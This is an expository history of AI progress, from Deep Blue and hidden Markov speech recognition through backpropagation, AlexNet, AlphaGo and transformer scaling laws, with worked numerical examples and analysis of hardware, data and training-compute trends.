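In the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent, and one rated 400 points above is expected to score 91 per cent. Kasparov's rating was about 2815. Deep Blue scored 58 per cent against him, which gives a performance rating of about 2875. If one of its two wins had been a loss, the same formula would have given about 2755. Hsu himself says nobody should take the figure too seriously after only six games.

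AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the match as the point when chess programs became superhuman. The games support the claim that a machine could beat the champion at normal tournament speed, but there were too few to show that it was reliably better. Hsu also reports that a smaller version, Deep Blue Jr., scored better than three to one against grandmasters working on the project, which would put its rating above 2700.

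Deep Blue's designers fulfilled Simon's 1957 forecast thirty years late, using Shannon's search design, custom chips and a hand-written scoring formula. These methods helped little with problems that lacked a list of legal moves or a good way to score a position. Hsu thought computers could master the Japanese game of shogi with similar methods, but he expected Go to remain too hard for them for some time. He also thought a desktop computer with a new chess chip might beat the world chess champion as early as 2000.

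### Old machines and new chess programs

Chess is a rare case where the effects of hardware and software can be measured separately, because old programs still run and ratings put them on one scale. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a strong program from 2016 with a hand-written scoring formula, in thousands of games against versions of itself that could examine fewer positions. He estimated that it would match Kasparov's rating of 2850 on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a PC processor from 1994.

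Hippke revised the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using speeds measured by running Stockfish on old computers. He started from a known rating and repeatedly halved the number of positions the program could examine.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
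| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Speed matters most when there is little of it. The first halving cost Stockfish 14 points, and the last cost 335.

By Hippke's revised estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a good 1997 PC, while the best PC programs of the time reached it in about 2006. Better software therefore improved play about as much as ten years of hardware progress. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so IBM's special chips seem to have put it about nine years ahead of PCs.

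The 1997 date may be too late. According to the table, playing at Kasparov's level takes roughly 80,000 positions per move. At 22.5 seconds per move, the pace of the rating list Hippke used, that is about 3,600 positions a second, and he lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200. At three minutes per move, the pace of the Deep Blue match, about 450 positions a second would be enough, and he lists a 386 from 1989 at 1,000. Hippke warns that matching speeds to years before 2000 can be wrong by a factor of a few, and old machines also had much less memory. His conclusion that software was worth about a decade is therefore uncertain by several years, and is more likely too low than too high.

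A newer program needs even less speed. The blog post *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025) describes slowing Stockfish 17.1 to the equivalent of about 100 positions a second. It still played at a rating of about 2900, judging by a 100-game match against Stockfish 1.0. But Stockfish 17.1 scores positions with a neural network trained on modern computers, and developers tested changes to even the older versions over thousands of fast games. Some of the gain from software therefore depended on fast hardware during development, so nobody could simply have written the same program in 1989.

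Hippke also tried the reverse, running an old program on a modern machine. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish. This doesn't show how large the gap was, because a program that loses every game could be 1,000 rating points weaker or 2,000. In a more informative match, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same eight years, a good PC became about eight times as fast.

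Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 Elo points. Hippke divides this by the rating gap between two Stockfish versions, which was 379 points on one list and 631 on another, and concludes that hardware explains 30 to 50 per cent of the progress. This probably overstates hardware's share. The 631 points come from matches between Stockfish versions, and if both ran on the same machine, the gap measures software alone. The 189 points from hardware should then be added to the total, which makes hardware's share 189 out of 820, or 23 per cent. Counting in doublings instead gives five for software (32-fold) and three for hardware (8-fold), so hardware's share is 38 per cent. All of these figures come from games of 30 seconds or less.

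### How a hidden Markov model chooses words

The Bakers' DRAGON program had used a statistical approach to speech based on the hidden Markov model. The speaker's sequence of words is "hidden" because the computer cannot observe it directly and can measure only the sounds each word produces. "Markov", after the mathematician Andrey Markov, refers to the simplifying assumption that the probability of the next word depends only on the current one.

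Suppose a program hears two words, and they might be "cold beer", "cold bear", "gold beer" or "gold bear". For each word it has a number for how well the word fits the sound. It also has a probability that the second word follows the first, which comes from counting. If "cold" occurs 10,000 times in a large collection of text and "beer" comes next 300 times, the probability is 0.03. With made-up numbers, and assuming that "cold" and "gold" are equally likely as first words, the program multiplies as follows:

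| Words | Fit of first word | Probability of second word after first | Fit of second word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold beer | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| cold bear | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| gold beer | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| gold bear | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |

The program chooses "cold beer" even though "gold" matches the first sound better. It does this without any knowledge of what beer is or a hand-written rule about it.

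For longer sentences, the Markov assumption also avoids the combinatorial explosion. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^30 possible sentences of ten words. But whatever comes after "beer" is equally likely whether the word before it was "cold" or "gold". The program can therefore keep "cold beer", the best route to "beer", and drop "gold beer" for good. It does the same for every other word in the vocabulary. Each further word then takes 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, comparisons, and a ten-word sentence takes about 9 million. (Real recognisers apply the same method to much shorter pieces of sound, with each word as a chain of them.)

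### From an hour per sentence to desktop dictation

The method needed a lot of text as well as computing. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has 25 million possible pairs, and a program needs enough examples of a pair to estimate its probability. Electronic text was scarce in the 1970s. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, Frederick Jelinek's speech group at IBM found its best supply in the company's legal files. IBM had transcribed documents containing 100 million words into machine-readable form while fighting antitrust cases. That is an average of only four words of text per possible pair, and because common pairs make up most of any text, many of the others would have appeared rarely or never.

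By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but each sentence took a mainframe all night to process. Jelinek joked that the system got better every time he fired a linguist. The Bakers had left IBM in 1979, impatient with its reluctance to sell a simpler product, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982.

Hardware limited what Dragon's early products could do. The National Research Council describes a 1984 program that let users open files by voice and a 1990 large-vocabulary dictation program that required users to pause after every word. Late in 1993 the Bakers judged that desktop computers would soon be fast enough to recognize continuous speech. They hired a new team to write the software and sold a quarter of the company to raise money. Dragon NaturallySpeaking went on sale in July 1997 with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a competing program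 in August, and together the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

The Bakers' hour-per-sentence program at IBM had been about 900 times too slow for live use. Closing that gap takes about ten doublings in speed, or 20 years at one doubling every two years, which fits the 1997 date well. But the 1997 program ran on a PC instead of a mainframe, and its vocabulary was 23 times as large, with over 500 times as many word pairs, so faster chips alone probably do not explain the improvement. Programmers had also found better ways to discard unlikely routes early.

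Government money also helped. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, and Dragon received its first DARPA contract in 1986. To avoid another argument about whether a system had met its target, the agency agreed on tests with the researchers in advance and ran them every year. All the groups quickly adopted whichever methods scored best. Critics thought this narrowed the range of ideas researchers tried. By about 1992, statistical methods had also displaced hand-written rules in most research on parsing written language.

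Statistics also changed programs that reasoned about evidence. In 1988 Judea Pearl of the University of California published the standard work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. They can handle the overlapping evidence that was a problem for MYCIN. For example, a network can include a link from burns to weak immune defences, so the program does not count the same evidence twice. Microsoft used Bayesian networks in the Office 97 help assistant.

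### Backpropagation with two weights

In a 1986 paper in *Nature*, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented backpropagation, a method for training neural networks with several layers. The method calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and moving back layer by layer.

The smallest useful example has one input, one unit in the middle and one output. The first weight multiplies the input, and the second multiplies the result:

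h = w₁ × x and y = w₂ × h

Suppose the input *x* is 1 and the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. Then *h* is 0.5 and the output *y* is 1. If the correct answer *t* is 2, the output is too low by 1. The usual measure of error is ½(y − t)², which here is 0.5.

- Output: the error changes at a rate of y − t = −1 as the output rises, so a higher output would reduce it.
- Second weight: raising w₂ raises the output at a rate of h = 0.5, so the error changes at a rate of −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
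- First weight: raising w₁ raises *h* at a rate of x = 1, and w₂ then doubles the effect, so the error changes at a rate of −1 × 2 × 1 = −2.

Each weight now moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.2 to 0.7 and w₂ rises by 0.05 to 2.05. The new output is 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.435, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. Repeating the procedure brings the error closer to zero.

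In a large network, the calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it, so one pass forwards and one pass backwards give the rate at which the error changes with each weight. Nudging the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. Real networks also pass each unit's sum through a curve, because two layers without one could do no more than a single layer whose weight is w₁ × w₂. The backward calculation also multiplies by the slope of that curve.

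### LeCun's digit readers

The first prominent success for backpropagation was reading handwritten digits. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs reported on a network that took in 16-by-16-pixel images of digits from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. They trained it on 7,291 digits and tested it on 2,007 others.

LeCun's design, a convolutional network, uses the same small detector across the whole image. A detector that covers a patch of 5 by 5 dots has 25 weights. Applied to 64 patches with separate weights for each, it would require the network to learn 1,600 numbers, but sharing the weights reduces this to 25. Sharing also lets the network recognise a stroke anywhere in the image after learning it in one corner. The whole network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate numbers to learn.

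Training went through the examples 23 times and took three days on a Sun workstation. The total was about 65 billion FLOP, or 250,000 a second, counting six operations per connection for each example (two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass). After training, the network misread 5 per cent of the test digits.

In 1998 LeCun's group described a larger version, LeNet-5, with about 340,000 connections. Training on 60,000 digits took two to three days, and the error on a different set of test digits was below 1 per cent. The same way of counting gives about 2.5 trillion FLOP for the training, 38 times as much as in 1989. That is a doubling about every 21 months, close to the 20 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for the period before 2010. Two networks are not enough to establish a trend, but researchers who could wait only a few days for a result could enlarge their networks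 only as their computers got faster.

Bell Labs also developed special chips for neural networks. In 1996 NCR built the digit reader into machines that processed cheques for banks.

### What held larger networks back

Computing speed limited the size of neural networks. A network with 1,000 times as many connections as the 1989 digit reader, trained on 100 times as many examples, would have taken about 800 years to train on the same workstation. Much faster machines existed by the 1990s. Even without its chess chips, Deep Blue was about 45,000 times as fast as the workstation had been during the 1989 training run. But a supercomputer cost far more than a university group could spend on an unfashionable method.

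The 1989 results show the shortage of labelled data. After training, the network misread only 0.14 per cent of the digits it had trained on, but 5 per cent of new ones. It had almost nothing left to learn from its examples, so it needed more examples or a better design, and longer training on a faster computer would hardly have helped. Labels also cost money, because a person had to say what each image showed. Speech and language researchers had an easier time when they trained models to predict the next word, since ordinary text already contains it.

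Networks with many layers were also hard to train for a mathematical reason. Most researchers computed each unit's output with an S-shaped curve whose slope is at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies by that slope at each layer. After ten layers the product is less than a millionth, so the earliest layers hardly change unless large weights compensate. In 2006 Hinton's group got deeper networks to learn by training one layer at a time before training them all together. By 2011 other researchers had found that better starting weights and a simpler curve, with a slope of 1 for positive inputs, gave much of the same benefit. These remedies did not require new hardware, which supports the view that training difficulties were a separate obstacle from slow computers.

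A 2010 experiment by Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano supports the other two explanations, faster hardware and more data. The group trained networks with up to 12 million weights to recognise handwritten digits, using ordinary backpropagation without training the layers separately. It ran the networks on graphics processors and made up for the shortage of examples by distorting the digits in new ways on each pass. The error rate fell to 0.35 per cent. However, recognising digits is an easy task. The experiment also changed speed and data together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

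### Funding and attention from 1991 to 2011

The National Research Council's yearly totals for federal AI research end in 1988, and the evidence after that is incomplete. DARPA's information sciences budget, which had fallen to $22 million by 1996, is a poor substitute because it excluded applied research and partly funded other subjects, such as microelectronics. DARPA's applied programme for intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995, or $127 million in 2025 dollars.

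Even if both budgets had gone entirely to AI, they would have totalled only about half of the $187 million that DARPA spent on AI research in 1988. Other DARPA programmes also funded some AI, so the true fall may have been smaller, but it still looks like a substantial cut, especially after inflation.

Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By then researchers were spread across about a dozen specialised meetings instead of two general ones. Haigh has found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers, but grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for students and young researchers.

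Commercial use of AI grew in the same years. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, and large companies such as IBM and Hitachi held most of them. Changes in the rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the increase. Most of the technology was part of larger products, and customers had no reason to think of it as AI.

The decline looks steeper than it was because some work took new labels, such as "business logic" for the rules of expert systems. Neural-network research was usually labelled "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", but these were not simply new names for AI. Pattern recognition had been a largely separate community since the 1950s, often in engineering departments, and IBM had never regarded its speech group as doing AI. A count of work labelled "AI" therefore misses some research that had left the field and some that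 was never part of it.

Neural networks attracted new interest in the mid-1990s but remained a minority subject. The leading AI textbook of 1995, by Russell and Norvig, gave them one of its 27 chapters. Much of the research continued in Canada and Switzerland. Hinton had moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto, partly because he objected to computer scientists' work on the American missile defence programme.

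In 2011 IBM's Watson, a system that searched millions of documents for likely answers, beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM was again willing to call its product artificial intelligence. That year Apple also brought speech recognition to the iPhone with Siri, which used the same basic statistical approach as Dragon. The phone only recorded the speech, and computers in a data centre converted it to text.

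## 2012 to 2019: deep learning on graphics processors

Between 1996 and 2004 the speed of a single processor on standard tests rose 28-fold, or about 52 per cent a year. Over the next seven years it rose only about fourfold, or 20 per cent a year, according to scores in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012). A Pentium 4 from 2004 ran at 3,200 MHz (3.2 billion clock cycles a second) and a Pentium from 2011 at 2,900 MHz, so the later gain came from doing more in each cycle. Researchers who wanted much larger neural networks could no longer just wait for ordinary processors to get faster.

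### The end of Dennard scaling

The slowdown was mainly a problem of heat. A transistor uses power at a rate of roughly

P = α × C × V² × f

where *α* is the share of the time it spends switching, *C* its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock rate. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in step. Suppose they make it 1.4 times smaller in each direction. Capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor of 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Power per transistor then falls by half, but twice as many transistors fit on the same area, so the chip runs faster and gives off no more heat than before.

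If the voltage stays constant, the effects of the smaller capacitance and the faster clock on power cancel out. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

Manufacturers had never followed Dennard's rule exactly. They lowered voltages more slowly than they shrank transistors, and power per unit of chip area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes two physical limits they then reached. Voltages were hard to reduce below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. The article dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, though chip designers were already changing their approach by about 2005. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing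 Performance* (2011) explains that faster clocks needed more power, and that chips already used so much that it was doubtful whether using more made economic sense.

Moore's law continued, so designers still had more transistors to work with each year. They used them to put several processors on one chip, which helps only if a program can divide its work. If a share *s* of the work must go one step at a time, *n* processors speed up the whole program by

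speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

With 512 processors, a program that is one tenth sequential runs less than 10 times as fast as on one. If one thousandth is sequential, it runs about 340 times as fast.

### Matrix multiplication on graphics processors

Neural networks have a very small sequential share, because most of their work is matrix multiplication. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a perceptron does. Put each unit's weights in a row of a table *W* and each image's inputs in a column of a table *X*. The output of unit *i* for image *j* is then

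yᵢⱼ = wᵢ₁x₁ⱼ + wᵢ₂x₂ⱼ + … + wᵢₙxₙⱼ

No output in the layer depends on any other, so a machine can calculate them in any order or all at once.

One layer of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous, has 4,096 units with 4,096 inputs each. Its designers trained it on 128 images at a time. For each set of 128, the layer computes 524,288 separate outputs, which takes about 2.1 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition.

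A graphics processor (GPU) suits this kind of work because engineers designed it for a similar job, calculating the colours of many dots on a screen by the same formula. The Nvidia GTX 580, a card for video games, has 512 simple arithmetic units and a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. An ordinary processor devotes much of its area to predicting which instruction will come next. It may have 60 instructions in progress, including about 15 unresolved branches, and in tests on one Intel chip about 19 per cent of the instructions were wasted. Matrix multiplication needs no such predictions. Alpha-beta search in chess, by contrast, skips lines based on the results so far, so it is much harder to spread over hundreds of units.

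Processing many images together also saves memory traffic. The weights of that layer take up 67 megabytes, and the GTX 580 takes about 0.35 milliseconds to read them. The arithmetic for a single image takes 0.02 milliseconds, so the card would spend most of its time waiting for the weights. For 128 images, the arithmetic takes 2.7 milliseconds, and the card still reads the weights only once.

Gamers had paid for most of the development of graphics processors. Manufacturers could spread the cost of a new design over millions of customers, the same advantage that had allowed general-purpose workstations to overtake Lisp machines in the 1980s. Researchers had proposed graphics processors for machine learning by 2005 and trained convolutional networks on them by 2006, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Nvidia made this easier in 2007 with CUDA, a set of tools for writing non-graphics programs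 for its cards.

### AlexNet

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues gathered the photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. An annual contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for testing. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its top-five error was the share of images for which none of the five was correct.

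In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a top-five error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Their network, AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has 60 million weights in eight layers. Training went through the images about 90 times and took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost about $500 each at launch.

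The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were also trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network had an error of 18.2 per cent, 8 points lower than the runner-up. Because the runner-up also averaged several classifiers, this gap probably understates the advantage of the new approach.

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated AlexNet's training compute by both of the usual methods in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of a post titled *AI and compute* (2018). One forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiplications with their additions, and training takes six FLOP for each such pair, as it did in LeCun's networks:

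1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion × 6 = 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The chip-time method gives about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Two cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, ran for five and a half days, and the method assumes they averaged 33 per cent of that speed. The close match is partly luck, because the 33 per cent is a guess and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

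Training AlexNet took about 7.5 million times as much computation as training LeCun's 1989 digit reader, which needed about 65 billion FLOP. The training time less than doubled, so nearly all of the increase in computation came from hardware that ran about 4 million times as fast in practice. On the 1989 workstation, training AlexNet would have taken about 62,000 years.

### Old and new parts

Most of AlexNet's design was old. Convolutional layers and backpropagation dated from the 1980s, and others had already trained networks on graphics processors and used distorted images as training data. Its activation function, the simpler curve with a slope of 1 for positive inputs, was also in use by 2010.

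| Part | Origin | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 1980s | Removing a middle one costs about 2 points of top-one accuracy |
| Simpler curve | 2010 or earlier | A smaller network trained six times as fast |
| Randomly altered colours | New form of an older method | Top-one error over 1 point lower |
| Scaling each unit's output by its neighbours' | New form of an older method | Top-one error 1.4 points lower |
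| Splitting a larger network over two cards | New arrangement | Top-one error 1.7 points lower |
| Dropout | Same group, 2012 | Much less overfitting, but twice as many training steps |

Top-one error counts only the program's best guess. The effects in the table need not add up, because the Toronto group measured them separately.

Dropout reduced overfitting, the tendency of a large network to memorise its training examples. The network had 60 million weights, but the training labels supplied only about 12 million bits of information, since choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits. For each training image, dropout randomly switched off each unit in two of the layers with a probability of one half. This made memorising harder because a unit could not rely on any particular other unit. After training, all the units stayed on and the program halved their outputs. The group also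 trained on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the number of different examples by 2,048, though many were nearly identical.

The largest change was in scale. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and computing. They call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Their experiment changed data, hardware and design together, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed. But the 1989 digit reader already made almost no errors on its training examples, which suggests that a fast graphics card without a dataset like ImageNet would have achieved much less.

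Computer-vision researchers, who had been sceptical of neural networks, switched to them within a year or two. A leading conference had recently rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. By 2015 larger networks and better hardware had cut the error by a further factor of three.

### AlphaGo: learned judgement and search

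The methods that worked for chess had worked poorly for Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means about 3.9 billion lines of play, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Nobody had a good formula for scoring a position either, because a stone's value can depend on stones on the far side of the board.

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, used neural networks to deal with both problems. David Silver and his colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2016. A policy network trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games learned to predict the next move correctly 57 per cent of the time. A copy of that network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A value network learned from the copy's games to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. Training took about a month on 50 graphics processors.

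During a game, AlphaGo built up a search tree one line at a time. At each position it followed the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where *Q* is the average result so far of lines through that move, *P* the policy network's probability for it, *N* the number of visits to the position, *n* the number of visits to the move, and *c* a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. One move has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.50, so its total is 0.57. Another has a probability of only 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.45, so its total is 0.65 and the search tries it next. If its average is still 0.45 after six more visits, its total drops to 0.54 and the search returns to the favourite. At the end of each line, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out from that position.

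This was close to Shannon's type B strategy, except that AlphaGo used examples to learn which moves were plausible. The formula also reduces the danger Shannon had seen in a crude filter, because the search still visits an unlikely move a few times, which can show that the move is good.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. That version had 22 times as many graphics processors as a version with 8, and won 77 per cent of its games against it, a lead of about 210 Elo points. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. It ran on 48 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks.

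### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without human games. Its single network had one output for move probabilities and another for the chance of winning. Starting from random weights, it played against itself, running 1,600 search simulations before each move. Training brought the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search had favoured, and its estimated chance of winning closer to the actual result. The improved network made later searches better, which produced better training examples.

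After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It played using 4 TPUs, while the older program used 48, so the gain came from better methods and more training. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, by 89 games to 11.

Search still added a great deal of strength. DeepMind rated the larger version at 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without looking ahead, slightly below the rating of the program that had beaten Fan Hui. Two months later DeepMind applied the same approach to chess with AlphaZero, which was at least as strong as the best conventional programs. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

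Games suit this method unusually well because their rules determine exactly what each move does and who has won. A program can therefore generate as many correctly labelled examples as its owners can pay to compute, whereas nobody had a comparable source of labelled photographs.

### The break in training compute

AlphaGo Zero's training used about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet's had five years earlier. For the longer record, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute in each period:

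| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The usual figure of about 20 months for the early period is rounded. Extending that period to 2011 adds seven systems and gives 19.6 months.

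There are only nineteen systems, but the fitted line rises from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or nearly 33 doublings. Even if the total at one end were wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time would still be between about 19 and 24 months. The early data therefore support a slow average rate, but they are too sparse to show whether growth was steady from decade to decade. The choice of systems could also affect the result, because the study included mainly well-known or much-cited work.

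It is much clearer that the pace changed than when it changed. There was no sudden jump around 2010, and starting the later period in 2012 gives almost the same doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because, before AlexNet, researchers were already training large models on graphics processors and speech-recognition groups were turning to deep learning.

In 2019, OpenAI added older systems to its analysis of training compute and found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. The booms and winters in AI funding seemed to have little effect on this rate. That makes sense if researchers mostly used whatever machine they had, so that their training runs grew with the speed of ordinary computers. But the older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, so a slump lasting several years might not show up in them.

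The separate group of very large models is the least certain finding. It begins with AlphaGo in late 2015 and consists mostly of projects at large companies. Sevilla and colleagues picked out these models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. Other reasonable thresholds give doubling times of 10 to 12 months, so the growth rate does not depend much on the choice. But any threshold will produce a group of large models even if no separate trend exists, and the researchers say they are not confident that one does.

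### Why OpenAI found 3.4 months

OpenAI first gave its much shorter doubling time as 3.5 months (AI Impacts, *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, 2018) and later corrected it to 3.4. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the same years, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they had 31 systems and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small number of systems does not explain most of the difference.

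The choice of years matters more. Systems from December 2017 to early 2022 give a doubling time of 4.5 months. Both parts of the period show faster growth than the whole, which gives 5.7 months, because the lines for the two parts do not meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, 20 times lower. A few very large runs had raised the end of the earlier line, especially AlphaGo Master, which used about 22 times as much computation as any system before it.

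Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the large models separately. The regular models then have similar doubling times before and after December 2017, at 4.5 and 4.2 months. Separate trends fit the data after 2017 better than a single trend does, although the first two years of the large-model trend are based on only seven systems, several of them versions of AlphaGo.

Some people doubted at the time that growth could continue at the rate OpenAI reported. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments would soon become too expensive. A doubling every 3.4 months is 11.5-fold growth a year. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending would still have to grow about eightfold annually. Starting from $5 million of hardware in 2018, a single training run would have needed a trillion dollars' worth by early 2024, about as much as OpenAI said the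 world spent on hardware each year. OpenAI had acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

### From public grants to company laboratories

In 2013, soon after AlexNet, Google bought DNNresearch, the small company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had founded, and Facebook hired LeCun to set up a laboratory. In early 2014 Google bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. The purchase payments went to the companies' previous owners, so the laboratories' running costs are a better measure of research funding.

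DeepMind, a company laboratory, reported costs of about £570 million for 2018, or roughly $980 million in 2025 dollars. That was more than the US government spent on all AI research in 1988, at the height of the expert-systems boom, when the total was $746 million in the same dollars. Government funding had also grown, and US civilian agencies alone requested about $974 million for AI research for the 2020 fiscal year.

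Venture investment grew even faster. The 2019 edition of Stanford's AI Index put worldwide investment in AI start-ups at $1.3 billion in 2010 and $40.4 billion in 2018, a 27-fold increase after inflation. These totals included investment in any company that investors classed as AI.

The cost of individual training runs is harder to establish. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game *StarCraft II*, but warn that both are rough. OpenAI thought in 2018 that the hardware for the largest runs had cost less than $10 million to buy. If hardware lasts three years, a 40-day run uses less than 4 per cent of its life, so a run on $5 million of hardware would account for only about $180,000 of the purchase price. Most of the gap probably reflects the difference between renting chips at public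 prices and owning them, so the claim that a run of this period "cost millions" is ambiguous unless the basis is specified. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

Companies that already owned large data centres could buy or borrow chips on a scale that few university groups could afford. OpenAI therefore suggested that governments consider giving academic researchers more money. OpenAI's own projects came to depend on Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that Microsoft provided $500 million in cloud-computing credits.

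Important research was still possible on a modest budget. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models, and described a system that needed only about 15 times as much training compute as AlexNet.

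## 2020 to 2026: scaling laws, language models and industrial spending

Before the transformer, most language networks processed a text one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer processes all the words of a training text in parallel. Nearly all of its computation is matrix multiplication, which developers can spread over thousands of chips, so a company with enough money could train a much larger network in the same few months.

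### Attention and next-word training

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers. In the operation called attention, each token collects information from the tokens before it. The network gives every earlier token a score *s* for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token j = e^(sⱼ) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

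When the network processes "it" in the sentence "The bottle fell off the shelf and it broke", it might give "bottle" a score of 2 and "fell" and "shelf" scores of 0. If the other words are left out, the shares are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the new list of numbers for "it" draws mainly on "bottle". Training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, so nobody has to write a rule about pronouns. A large transformer repeats this step in dozens of layers. The network scores each token against all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many scores.

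During training, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "beer" came after "cold" and the network had given it a probability of 3 per cent, the error is 3.5. At 30 per cent, it is 1.2. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights. The hidden Markov models of the 1980s made the same kind of prediction from the previous word or two, whereas a transformer can use thousands of earlier tokens. Developers turn the trained network into an assistant such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, by training it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies.

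### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve. If developers divide their computing sensibly between a larger network and more text, the average error *L* on new text follows a power law,

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

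where *C* is the training compute and *C₀* a constant. Ten times as much compute always multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^20 times as much, or about a million-fold. As in chess search, steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing. But the formula made large runs easier to justify, because a developer could fit the curve to small, cheap models and predict the error of a large one before paying for it.

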